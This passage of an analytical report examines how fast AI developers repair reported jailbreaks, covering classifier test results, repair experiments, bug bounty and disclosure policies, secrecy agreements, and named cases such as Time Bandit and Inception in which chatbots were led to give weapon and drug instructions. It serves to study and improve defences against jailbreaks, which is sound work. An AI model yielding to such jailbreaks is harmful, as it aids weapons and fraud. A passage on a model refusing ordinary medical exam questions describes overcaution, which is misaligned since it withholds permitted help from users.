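The saving in computation is impressive, but the evidence on robustness is weaker because attackers found so few jailbreaks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the exchange classifier's rate, that chance is nearly half, so the results can't show that the final system is any harder to break than the exchange classifier. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

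Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none got all eight questions answered in that much detail. The only high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. But bounty participants may not be the strongest attackers. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in a test with 25 harmful biology requests, one jailbreak got between 92% and 100% of attempts past Anthropic's deployed classifier on three Claude models, with little loss in the quality of the models' answers.

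The paper's summary compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the original system, but in the paper's own comparison the older design's rate was only 0.073%. Refusal rates can also be much higher for particular groups of users than the average over all traffic. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable 5 refused ordinary medical exam questions, such as those on anatomy, far more often than Anthropic's reported average of under 5% of sessions would suggest. The researchers could not tell whether a classifier was responsible.

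Developers can sometimes correct such mistakes quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that just after Fable 5's launch, asking "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model. Within days, Fable 5 was answering the question normally.

Anthropic has to train a new probe for each new model, because the probe in its final system reads the internal activity of one particular model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in these tests. Training a probe takes little compute, and Anthropic can reuse the old examples. But if it doesn't train and test the new probe before release, the new model will have weaker protection than the old one.

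### Does a repair need long-term work?

Google expects fixes to need long-term work, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. For a single reported jailbreak, these experiments mostly support Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Peng and colleagues needed one example per method, and Sangfor needed about 30 examples and less than a day. Neither team had to retrain the chatbot. Piet and colleagues say retraining is so slow and expensive that a chatbot's refusal training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

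"A whole class" is too strong, however. The repairs worked well on close relatives of the examples, but some of those attempts still got through. The 10% and 14% detection rates show that a classifier may learn little about a method that looks different from its examples. Google is also right that some weaknesses need longer work. Anthropic had to redesign its classifiers to deal with attacks that hid information from each of them separately, and its papers on the two designs came out almost a year apart. Some of that time went into cutting costs, so the security work alone may have been faster.

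Quick repairs also depend on people reporting jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues recommend responsible disclosure and bug bounties because their method needs examples of a jailbreak before criminals have used it much.

But the experiments don't show how long a developer should take from receiving a report to releasing a fix. Peng and colleagues began with successful jailbreaks, and Piet and colleagues with a prepared collection. Neither had to find the report among many others, decide whether it was serious, or get a repair approved for a product with millions of users. Sangfor's 16 hours include two for confirming the threat and preparing examples, but not the time before staff noticed it or the final release review. Ming and colleagues say that the pace now depends on how quickly threats appear and pass that review, and no longer on engineering. A company with more products and more users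 to disrupt might reasonably spend longer on testing, but for most repairs of this kind that would take days or weeks, unless the tests kept failing.

Even an immediate fix comes too late for some kinds of harm. Peng and colleagues point out that responding after the fact works best when an attacker needs many conversations to do serious damage, as in a long fraud campaign. If one answer is enough to help someone make a weapon, the developer has to stop the jailbreak the first time anyone uses it.

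## What developers' reporting rules accept, exclude and keep secret

A quick fix to a classifier usually starts with an example of the jailbreak. If an outsider has the example, the developer's reporting rules largely determine whether it reaches the staff who train the classifier. Most large developers exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes. The highest-paying programmes that accept them require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

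### What 264 AI companies put in their policies

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 AI companies, taken from nine product lists by the market research firm Gartner. The sample ranges from OpenAI and DeepSeek to makers of data analysis software, but excludes businesses that only put a chatbot on their website. The team searched each company's site, the main bug bounty platforms and ordinary search engines. They found that 96 companies (36%) had no way to report any kind of flaw. Another 21 (8%) gave only a contact address, 16% had a vulnerability disclosure policy that offered no payment, and 40% ran a bug bounty.

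Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided what those companies had written into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82). One of the two then sorted the rest. The researchers also placed all the companies in three groups.

| Group | What the company does | Companies |
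|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Explains which AI flaws outsiders may report, or where to send them | 46 (17%) |
| Silent | Accepts reports of flaws but doesn't mention AI | 115 (44%) |
| Restrictive | Refuses reports of AI flaws, or has no reporting channel | 103 (39%) |

The label "restrictive" is a little misleading, because 96 of those 103 companies have no channel at all and only seven explicitly refused AI reports. "Proactive" is generous too, since the group includes eight companies, OpenAI among them, that excluded AI problems from their formal programmes but named somewhere else to send them. Companies whose policies don't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, is one such company, and it has fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

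Companies that mentioned jailbreaks usually excluded them. Piao and colleagues counted 11 mentions, of which eight put jailbreaks out of scope and three accepted them. By comparison, companies accepted prompt injection in 10 of 14 mentions and flaws exposing customers' data in all nine. The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks can't be generalized to the industry, because it is based on only 11 mentions and at least 253 companies stated no position.

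Policies that mention AI are more likely to promise a response within a stated period (about 65% do, compared with 31% of other policies) and to include a safe harbour (67%, compared with 18%). But a company can offer both for security flaws without offering either for jailbreaks.

The researchers also recovered older versions of the policies, mostly from the Internet Archive, and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. By then, academics had been asking since 2006 whether machine learning could be secure, and public reports of AI incidents went back to 2012. The lag was particularly long for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. Academics published the first such attack in 2016, but no company in the sample explicitly accepted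 reports of it until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

For jailbreaks the lag was much shorter. They became widely discussed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and companies began changing their policies more often in 2023. The study says the software company Asana began accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020. That date is doubtful, because the paper gives both March and June, and either would be surprisingly early for an attack that few people discussed before ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison with research and incidents is imprecise, and that companies may have accepted AI reports under general rules before naming them. The study is therefore good evidence of when companies began writing rules about AI flaws, but weak evidence of when they began fixing those flaws.

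### Why companies turn jailbreaks away

OpenAI has given much the same reason since 2023. TechTarget reported that the company's first bug bounty, launched that year, excluded the content of prompts and responses because model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". Three years later OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for AI misuse but still put jailbreaks out of scope. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second requirement is difficult for outside researchers to meet if they can't see which safeguard failed, even though the repair experiments suggest that a developer can often block a jailbreak by retraining a classifier.

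Google argued, in a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that complete mitigation may be infeasible. Companies treat prompt injection differently because it can harm a customer who did nothing wrong. Focusing on harm to users is reasonable for a programme meant to protect customers, but it doesn't work for a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon, because the people at risk aren't using the chatbot.

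Companies also exclude reports for more practical reasons. Across all types of AI flaw, eight companies excluded reports that showed too little impact, and five, including Meta, excluded results that staff couldn't reproduce. Jailbreaks can be hard to reproduce because the same prompt may work once and then fail repeatedly. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection only if the attack works at least half the time. It sets no such threshold for jailbreaks. One that high would miss dangerous jailbreaks, since an attacker can keep trying.

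Developers also have to deal with poor reports, which leave staff less time for real ones. Under its bug bounty rules of 7 May 2026, Anthropic may close false or theoretical reports that are from automated scanners or written by AI, and it requires a working demonstration. But those rules cover security flaws and don't show how many jailbreak reports the company receives. The claim that jailbreak reports would overwhelm a security team is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

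Many jailbreaks also produce nothing worth protecting. OpenAI excludes those that only make a model use rude language or repeat information easily found with a search engine. During the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said the potential jailbreaks people had disclosed to it produced either harmless answers or minor findings. Anthropic was defending its product at the time, but its later tests with weaker models supported that view of the Amazon report.

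A dangerous technique may produce a harmless answer. Anthropic asks security researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. A researcher who applies the same principle to a jailbreak might demonstrate it on a mild request, and the developer might then conclude that the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new. To prove otherwise, the researcher would have to obtain the information that the safeguards are meant to withhold.

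### The programmes that accept jailbreaks

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both began with temporary competitions. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that Anthropic would pay up to $15,000, with applications due by 16 August and replies in the autumn. By then, Anthropic had signed voluntary White House commitments that included making it easier for outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced the company's next competition, in which participants attacked classifiers it had not yet deployed. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses before release, but it doesn't help someone whose jailbreak already works on a public model.

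OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) covered a public model and invited people to find one prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) scheduled applications to open on 25 August and testing to start on 16 September, so an applicant who already had a working jailbreak on the first day would have waited 22 days to enter it.

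Anthropic and OpenAI now both run permanent bounties. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its classifiers and obtains detailed answers about biological threats. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned its competition into an ongoing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The current terms cover only biology, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe these as programmes for CBRN weapons. OpenAI stopped accepting entries for GPT-5.5 after 27 July and told participants to test GPT-5.6 instead, so a jailbreak that works only on GPT-5.5 no longer qualifies, even if customers still use that model.

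Anthropic's newest programme covers jailbreaks that make Fable 5 help with hacking. Quartz (2026) reported the plan in July, when the US government lifted its export controls on the model. Anthropic runs the programme through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties, but doesn't pay for these reports. The terms are unusually open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone may submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers.

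Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's programmes to outside pressure, because the suspension of Fable 5 gave the company a strong reason to show that it could handle reports of cyber jailbreaks. The timing fits that explanation, but a simpler reason may also be that information about software vulnerabilities helps defenders fix them, whereas publishing a way to obtain instructions for a biological weapon has little comparable benefit.

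The table compares the main programmes of the two companies. "Not stated" means that the programme's published description doesn't address the point.

| | Anthropic bug bounty, 7 May 2026 | Anthropic biology bounty, 16 March 2026 | Anthropic cyber programme, July 2026 | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, 25 March 2026 | OpenAI biology bounty, 9 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are jailbreaks in scope? | No; report by email | Universal ones about biological threats | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No, but some flaws may qualify case by case | Universal ones about biology |
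| Who may report? | Anyone not under US sanctions | Accepted applicants | Anyone | Researchers who apply | Accepted applicants |
| Payment | None for jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 | None | Possible for exceptions | Up to $50,000 |
| Confidentiality | Silence until Anthropic's written confirmation | Non-disclosure agreement, including fixed jailbreaks | No agreement | Not stated | Non-disclosure agreement |
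| Response time | Acknowledgement within three business days | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Right to publish | Yes, with agreed timing | Only with consent | Yes, with agreed timing | Not stated | Only with consent |
| Right to tell other developers | Yes | Not without consent | Yes | Not stated | Unclear |
| Safe harbour | Yes, but unclear for jailbreaks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

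Anthropic also accepts universal jailbreaks of Claude that reveal information about biological threats, through a form linked from its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page (2026), dated 16 March. The page doesn't mention an application, a payment or a secrecy agreement. Five months later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a researcher outside the bounties had nowhere to disclose a CBRN jailbreak safely to a developer. That claim is too strong for biological jailbreaks of Claude, although Anthropic doesn't promise on the page to reply, and the form excludes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

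### The other large developers

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August 2026. Those programmes cover traditional security problems, such as breaking into another user's account or stealing company data.

Google relies on reporting tools inside its products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of them. With the first, a user gives an answer a thumbs-down and labels it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. The second is a form for reporting unlawful content, on which Google warns that it may not act on a submission. Neither has a place to describe the method used to get the answer, which engineers need for a technique fix. In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected up to August 2025, Google referred to a dedicated channel for abuse risks, so some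 kinds of report may have another route.

SpaceXAI tells researchers to email model issues to a safety address. This gives them a way to reach a named team, but doesn't by itself commit anyone to reading their reports.

Microsoft is harder to compare. Piao and colleagues found that it changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the sample, mainly to refine its rewards and how it evaluates reports. It also publishes a table of severity ratings for AI flaws, which helps researchers predict how Microsoft will rate a report but doesn't guarantee that the company will accept a jailbreak.

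The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, considered their disclosure practices and bug bounties in its Summer 2026 Safety Index. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. These grades are a poor guide to companies' reporting rules. Google DeepMind got the same grade as two companies that pay for jailbreaks, presumably because the category also covers how well companies test their own models.

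### Reports that reach the wrong place

Suppose a chemist finds a jailbreak that gets Claude to explain how to make a nerve agent. Anthropic's biology bounty and its public form don't cover chemical weapons, and its cyber programme covers only hacking. Its bug bounty excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them, and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different one. She can write to both, but the rules don't make clear whether the promise to acknowledge reports within three business days applies to excluded reports.

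The gaps in these rules are well documented, but any resulting delay is mostly inferred. Staff might forward a misdirected report within the hour, and OpenAI says its safety and security teams may move reports between their two programmes. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that, in their experience, getting a company's attention for a finding took personal contacts there, which most researchers don't have.

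Given their written exclusions, companies probably close some jailbreak reports as out of scope and do nothing more, but it is unclear how often this happens. Closing a report may only mean that the company won't pay for it. In a 2024 version of its bug bounty rules, OpenAI told people to submit model issues through a feedback form instead of Bugcrowd, the company that managed the programme. This excluded those issues from payment and the normal security process, but OpenAI could still have fixed them.

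The problem is worse when the chatbot belongs to a company that didn't build the model. A user who jailbreaks a shop's or bank's assistant may not know whose model it runs on. Piao and colleagues found that 48% of companies that provide models addressed AI flaws in their policies, compared with 17% of other AI companies. So the report may first reach a business that has no rules for handling it and can't retrain the model. The researchers recommend that such businesses forward reports or name the model provider so that people can contact it directly.

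Legal uncertainty may stop some researchers from reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to obtain harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that safe harbours may not apply to jailbreaks when security programmes exclude them. Anthropic's disclosure policy, for example, excludes adversarial testing of models, but it also welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email and offers safe harbour for research that follows the policy. A researcher could reasonably wonder whether that safe harbour covers testing for jailbreaks.

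A developer could fix this without making jailbreaks eligible for its bounty. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI promised safe harbour for research on model issues, even though it refused to pay for the results.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic judges entries to its biology bounty by an internal rubric for detail and accuracy, and at its "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) was more specific about its top prize, which required a single prompt to get answers to all five questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Smaller awards were at the company's discretion.

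Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A full marking scheme for questions about biological weapons would reveal what a good answer contains, and participants could tune their jailbreaks to satisfy the markers without obtaining anything useful. But these reasons don't justify hiding how a developer converts a mark into a severity level. Anthropic has published a draft scale that makes this conversion for cyber jailbreaks, and has asked outsiders to criticise it.

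Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers grade reports too low, because developers like to advertise how well their models resist attack and a universal jailbreak is bad publicity. The conflict of interest is real, but no one has shown how often it changes a grade. Measuring that would require reports graded by both the developer and an independent expert. A low grade also doesn't always mean a slow fix. A company might refuse to pay for a jailbreak because it worked on only three of five questions, yet add it to the classifier's training data the same week.

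The size of the rewards could itself cause some delay. A researcher whose jailbreak answers three questions may get a small award for reporting it now, or $50,000 for reporting it once it answers all five, so she may well keep working on it. The risk that someone else will win first is a reason to report sooner, since OpenAI offered the full GPT-5.5 reward only to the first successful entry. Which effect is stronger is unknown.

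### What the secrecy agreements cover

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they may not reveal any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed protects almost everyone. Publishing a universal jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous while it still works, and the companies also give participants confidential test questions. There is some reason for secrecy afterwards too, because the fix may cover only the exact prompt, or the same method may still work on another developer's model.

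These are good arguments for withholding the method, perhaps for a long time. They are much weaker arguments for withholding the fact that a jailbreak existed, the date the researcher reported it and the date the company fixed it. Outsiders need those dates to calculate the exposure window. Because of the agreements, they can't tell how quickly developers fix jailbreaks in the programmes where researchers and developers are in closest contact, and where fixes may well be fastest.

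The more serious concern is a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Suppose a researcher reports one to company A under a non-disclosure agreement, and A fixes it in 20 days. Company B's chatbot has the same weakness. If the agreement stops the researcher from telling B, then B's customers and the public depend on A to warn B or on someone else to find and report the jailbreak. It could keep working on B's chatbot for months longer than on A's, although B's engineers might have fixed it just as quickly had they known.

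Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally ambiguous whether these agreements let researchers warn a second company. Anthropic's own documents differ on this. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers to report separately to every affected AI company and promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. But that policy covers security flaws and excludes jailbreaks, so a bounty participant would be unwise to rely on it against an agreement she had signed.

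The bounty's terms let Anthropic share or publish whatever participants submit, so the company can warn other developers itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has arranged for its members to exchange such information. If they use the arrangement promptly, the agreements may cause little delay among those three. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to disclose how much they use it. Although the agreements' restrictive wording is documented, no public case shows that one kept a jailbreak working at a second company, so the harm to other developers remains an inference.

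Secrecy terms may also drive researchers away. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign a secrecy agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it, particularly when they may not get paid. Users of the forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, and one said the agreement was a lot to ask in an area that interested them. Forum comments are weak evidence that skilled people are staying away, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X. The developer then gets no notice, and anyone who reads the post can use the jailbreak while engineers work on a fix.

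### Whether a written record could help plaintiffs

A developer might also avoid answering reports for fear of lawsuits. If someone used a jailbroken chatbot to cause serious harm, the victims could try to show that the company had been negligent. An employee's reply to an earlier report of the same jailbreak would show that the company knew about it. In 2024, legal scholars warned that this kind of liability could discourage developers from documenting their models' risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who cite that warning, argue that it also gives companies a reason not to acknowledge jailbreak reports.

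OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI, has been cited as evidence that companies worry about liability. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI backed away from it after public criticism. The episode shows that OpenAI cared about lawsuits over catastrophes, but not that fear of lawsuits affected how the company handled jailbreak reports.

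Legal risk could also give companies a reason to answer reports. A researcher who emails a company keeps a dated copy, so the evidence of a warning exists even if the company doesn't reply. A company that had ignored a detailed report would probably look worse in court than one that could produce a prompt reply and a record of the repair. Ignorance is a better defence if the company never receives the report, which gives it a reason not to open a reporting channel. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have both expanded their channels since 2024, which suggests that other considerations outweigh this one, at least for them.

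A cautious lawyer might still advise engineers to fix a reported jailbreak quickly and put as little as possible in writing. The researcher would then hear nothing, even though the company had acted on her report.

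## What happened when researchers reported jailbreaks

There are few public accounts of individual jailbreak reports, and none of those below gives all the dates needed to calculate an exposure window. Most come from the person who made the report. They show how some developers replied or failed to reply, and two describe jailbreaks that still worked many months after they were discovered.

### Time Bandit, January 2025

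In January 2025, CERT/CC published an advisory on Time Bandit, a ChatGPT jailbreak that the researcher Dave Kuszmar had found. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks*, it made GPT-4o produce illicit content, and CERT/CC warned that a motivated attacker could use it on a large scale. The jailbreak worked in ordinary conversation and through ChatGPT's search function, so a fix would have had to cover both.

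SecurityWeek reports no reply from OpenAI and no date for a fix, so the case provides little evidence of how long Time Bandit kept working. It does show that CERT/CC was willing to treat a jailbreak as a software vulnerability while OpenAI's own bug bounty excluded jailbreaks.

The same article has better evidence on older jailbreaks. OpenAI had already fixed two of them, Evil Jailbreak and Leo, in ChatGPT, but the cyber threat intelligence company Kela found that both still worked on R1, a new model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Within days, Kela reported that such jailbreaks also worked on Qwen 2.5-VL, which the Chinese company Alibaba had just released. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, another security company, got three more known methods to work on DeepSeek, including Deceptive Delight, which had succeeded 65% of the time on average against eight models in autumn 2024.

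DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't need a private report to learn about these jailbreaks, which were known before their models came out. Whatever OpenAI had done to stop the jailbreaks in ChatGPT didn't protect users of the newer models. Kela and Palo Alto Networks sell security services, so they benefit from alarming results. But OpenAI's repairs also count in developers' favour, and such repairs are rarely reported on their own.

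### Inception and a second jailbreak, April 2025

Kuszmar next reported a jailbreak he called Inception. CERT/CC published it on 25 April 2025 together with a second jailbreak, reported by Jacob Liddle. Inception worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral AI and X's Grok. Liddle's worked on all of them except Meta AI. Both needed almost no change in wording from one service to the next, which CERT/CC took as a sign that many AI systems share a weakness. It rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but warned that attackers could use them to get help with weapons, drugs, phishing emails and malicious software.

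CERT/CC's note is unclear about fixes. CERT/CC wrote that "various affected vendors" had made statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the note's company-by-company record contains only one statement, from DeepSeek. According to that record, CERT/CC had received no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X, and their status was unknown for both jailbreaks. Microsoft has no entry, so readers can't tell whether or when CERT/CC notified it.

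DeepSeek replied on 27 March, 21 days after CERT/CC contacted it. The example in the report apparently included what looked like the model's hidden instructions and internal settings. DeepSeek said the model had made these up, so no information had leaked. It called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and said it would keep improving the model's protection.

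DeepSeek accepted that someone had got past its restrictions but disputed that this was the more serious kind of vulnerability. CERT/CC's note names DeepSeek among the services affected by Inception, yet also marks the company as "Not Affected". That label may only repeat DeepSeek's own position, since CERT/CC publishes companies' responses even when it disagrees with them. It does not show that DeepSeek fixed the problem.

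The missing statements aren't good evidence that the other companies did nothing. CERT/CC last revised the note four days after publishing it, so it wouldn't include later replies. Some companies may also have told CERT/CC about changes privately, which would explain the note's sentence about altered services. But the note doesn't specify which services changed, when they changed or whether rewordings still worked. Even with an experienced coordinator handling the case, outsiders can calculate how much notice most companies had but not how long any of them took to fix the problem.

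### An old jailbreak that still worked, May 2025

A month later, a team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel that included Michael Fire and Lior Rokach described a universal jailbreak that worked on many leading chatbots. Landymore reports in *It’s Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* that the technique was more than seven months old when the team tested it. Fire and Rokach said they had contacted the developers and found the response "underwhelming". Some companies didn't answer, and others said jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programs.

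The jailbreak lasted at least seven months, since it still worked at the end of that period. But the seven months began when the technique was discovered, not when the team reported it to the developers, who may have had the report for only a few weeks. The jailbreak still worked on many of the chatbots, but some may have resisted it, either because their developers had fixed it or because it had never worked on them.

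Landymore's headline that the companies "don't care" goes further than the evidence, since a company may still fix a jailbreak after calling it out of scope or ignoring the email. But at least two developers gave researchers no useful information about what would happen next.

Developers had other jailbreaks to deal with that spring. Landymore mentions one from a different group of security researchers that worked on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Copilot and Claude 3.7. Counting the two in CERT/CC's note, at least four jailbreaks affected several companies' chatbots at around the same time. A safety team might reasonably have worked on a defence against all of them before answering each reporter, though it could still have sent a short reply.

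Peter Garraghan, an AI security expert at Lancaster University, argued in response to the Ben-Gurion findings that companies should test language models continuously, as they would any other critical software. That would help with old jailbreaks in particular, because a developer that regularly tried known techniques on its own chatbot could find the ones that still worked without waiting for an outsider to report them.

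### An automatic reply from xAI, October 2025

Rich Barton-Cooper, one of the two researchers who have criticised developers' secrecy agreements, gives the clearest account of a report going unanswered. In October 2025 he emailed a universal jailbreak to safety@x.ai, the address that xAI, now SpaceXAI, gives for problems with its models. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave tell it, the email included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. One showed redacted step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automatic response.

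Barton-Cooper's account, published in August 2026, gives the month he sent his report, the address he used and the kind of evidence he included, so xAI could check it against its own records. If it is accurate, he followed the company's instructions to researchers when reporting a problem on an extremely dangerous subject. The automatic reply confirmed only that his email had arrived. For software flaws, CISA recommends an acknowledgement within two to three days to confirm that someone has read the report.

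It is unclear from the article whether the jailbreak still works. Someone at xAI may have read the email, reproduced the problem and updated a filter without writing back. Barton-Cooper himself judged the weapon instructions clear and usable, and the article doesn't mention an independent check by a chemist. Neither gap excuses the lack of a human reply, because xAI could have asked him for more detail if it doubted the instructions.

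Established organisations apparently have a different experience. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release and has contacts at others. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide by themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act on any particular report. These complaints don't include dates or name companies, and an outside tester will often consider its findings more urgent than the developer does. Still, Gleave has some reason to restrain his criticism, because FAR.AI depends on developers' cooperation for much of its testing.

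### Inception again, November 2026

Inception is the jailbreak claimed to have kept working the longest, but that claim is also the least certain. *Anthropic* (2026), an item on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, reported on 5 December 2026 a researcher's claim that Inception still worked on Claude. He said that he had told Anthropic about two jailbreaks for Claude and that the company had marked them "resolved". He said he tried Inception again with the same prompts a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and it worked. He also complained that Anthropic hadn't answered his messages about it.

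The researcher is almost certainly Kuszmar, because Inception is his name for the jailbreak and the Greek item links to an essay of his from July. AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reported that Anthropic went public on 19 November, which puts the retest in mid-November. That is about 20 months after CERT/CC notified Anthropic of Inception, and nearly 19 months after CERT/CC published the note.

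This claim remains unconfirmed. iGuRu.gr published the item under the byline "newsbot", and it relays the researcher's account without establishing which Claude model he tested, how many times he tried or what the chatbot told him. CERT/CC's public record doesn't contain the word "resolved" for Anthropic either. The company may have used the word in private correspondence, but that wouldn't necessarily mean it had fixed the problem, because staff can also mark a report as resolved when they decide the problem isn't serious or have finished dealing with the message.

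If the retest was accurate, there are several possible explanations:

- Anthropic never fixed Inception and closed the report anyway.
- It fixed the models of 2025, and a later model became vulnerable again because nobody included the old prompts in its tests.
- The researcher used an older model, or a route to Claude with fewer filters.
- Anthropic blocks Inception when someone uses it to ask about the most dangerous subjects, but not for milder requests.

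The first explanation would mean an exposure window of about 20 months, counted from CERT/CC's notification. The second would mean two shorter windows separated by a period of safety. The fourth might be a deliberate choice. According to iGuRu.gr, the researcher's jailbreaks got chatbots to give petrol bomb recipes, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up a plant to enrich uranium for weapons. Anthropic would probably put much less effort into blocking petrol bomb recipes than uranium enrichment advice, and iGuRu.gr doesn't specify which of the three Claude gave him in November.

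The researcher said that even the most basic blacklist should have caught the prompts. Adding one would have been easy, and so would keeping the prompts as a permanent test. If identical prompts did work on Anthropic's current models, it would be hard to blame engineering difficulty. But a blacklist blocks only the exact prompts on it, so it might have prevented an embarrassing retest without making Claude much safer.

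In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, Kuszmar (2026) described jailbreaks that worked on nearly all the major language models and called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research. A failure at Anthropic in the week of its stock market debut would help that case and attract far more attention than one in an ordinary week. This doesn't make his claim false, and his record of findings that CERT/CC considered worth publishing is a good reason to take it seriously until somebody checks it.

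This shouldn't be hard to check. CERT/CC handled the original report, so it could run the same prompts many times on a named Claude model and publish the success rate without the prompts. Anthropic could also say what it meant by "resolved" and when it made any change.

### How typical these cases are

The table compares the reports. "Not stated" means the public account doesn't include this information, so a developer may have made a fix that isn't listed here.

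| Jailbreak | Found | Reported | Reply | Claimed fix | Latest check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Bandit | Not stated | Through CERT/CC, by January 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | CERT/CC, according to SecurityWeek |
| Inception | Not stated | CERT/CC notified most developers on 6 March 2025 | Statement from DeepSeek only | Some unnamed services changed; Anthropic reportedly said "resolved" | Reportedly worked on Claude in November 2026; unconfirmed | CERT/CC; iGuRu.gr for "resolved" and the retest |
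| Liddle's jailbreak | Not stated | CERT/CC notified most developers on 6 March 2025 | Statement from DeepSeek only | Some unnamed services changed | Not stated | CERT/CC |
| Ben-Gurion team's jailbreak | More than seven months before the test | To developers, by May 2025 | Silence, or "out of scope" | Not stated | Worked on many chatbots in the team's test | The team, according to Landymore |
| Barton-Cooper's jailbreak | Not stated | To xAI, October 2025 | Automatic | Not stated | Not stated | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

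These cases almost certainly make developers look slower than they are, because a researcher whose report leads to a quick fix has little to write about. Suppose researchers report 100 jailbreaks, and developers fix 80 within a month and leave 20 open. If researchers publish accounts of one in twenty of the fixed jailbreaks and half of the open ones, the public will read 4 accounts of quick fixes and 10 of jailbreaks left open. Open jailbreaks would then make up 71% of the published accounts but only 20% of the reports. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the bias could easily be this large.

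Retesting old jailbreaks adds another bias. If people discovered one jailbreak that lasts a week and another that lasts a year every week, eventually about 53 jailbreaks would be working at any time, and 52 of them would be long-lasting. A researcher who tried old jailbreaks and wrote about one that still worked would nearly always have picked a long-lasting one, even though half of all jailbreaks stop working within a week. So even if Inception did last 20 months, that would be a poor guide to how long a typical jailbreak lasts.

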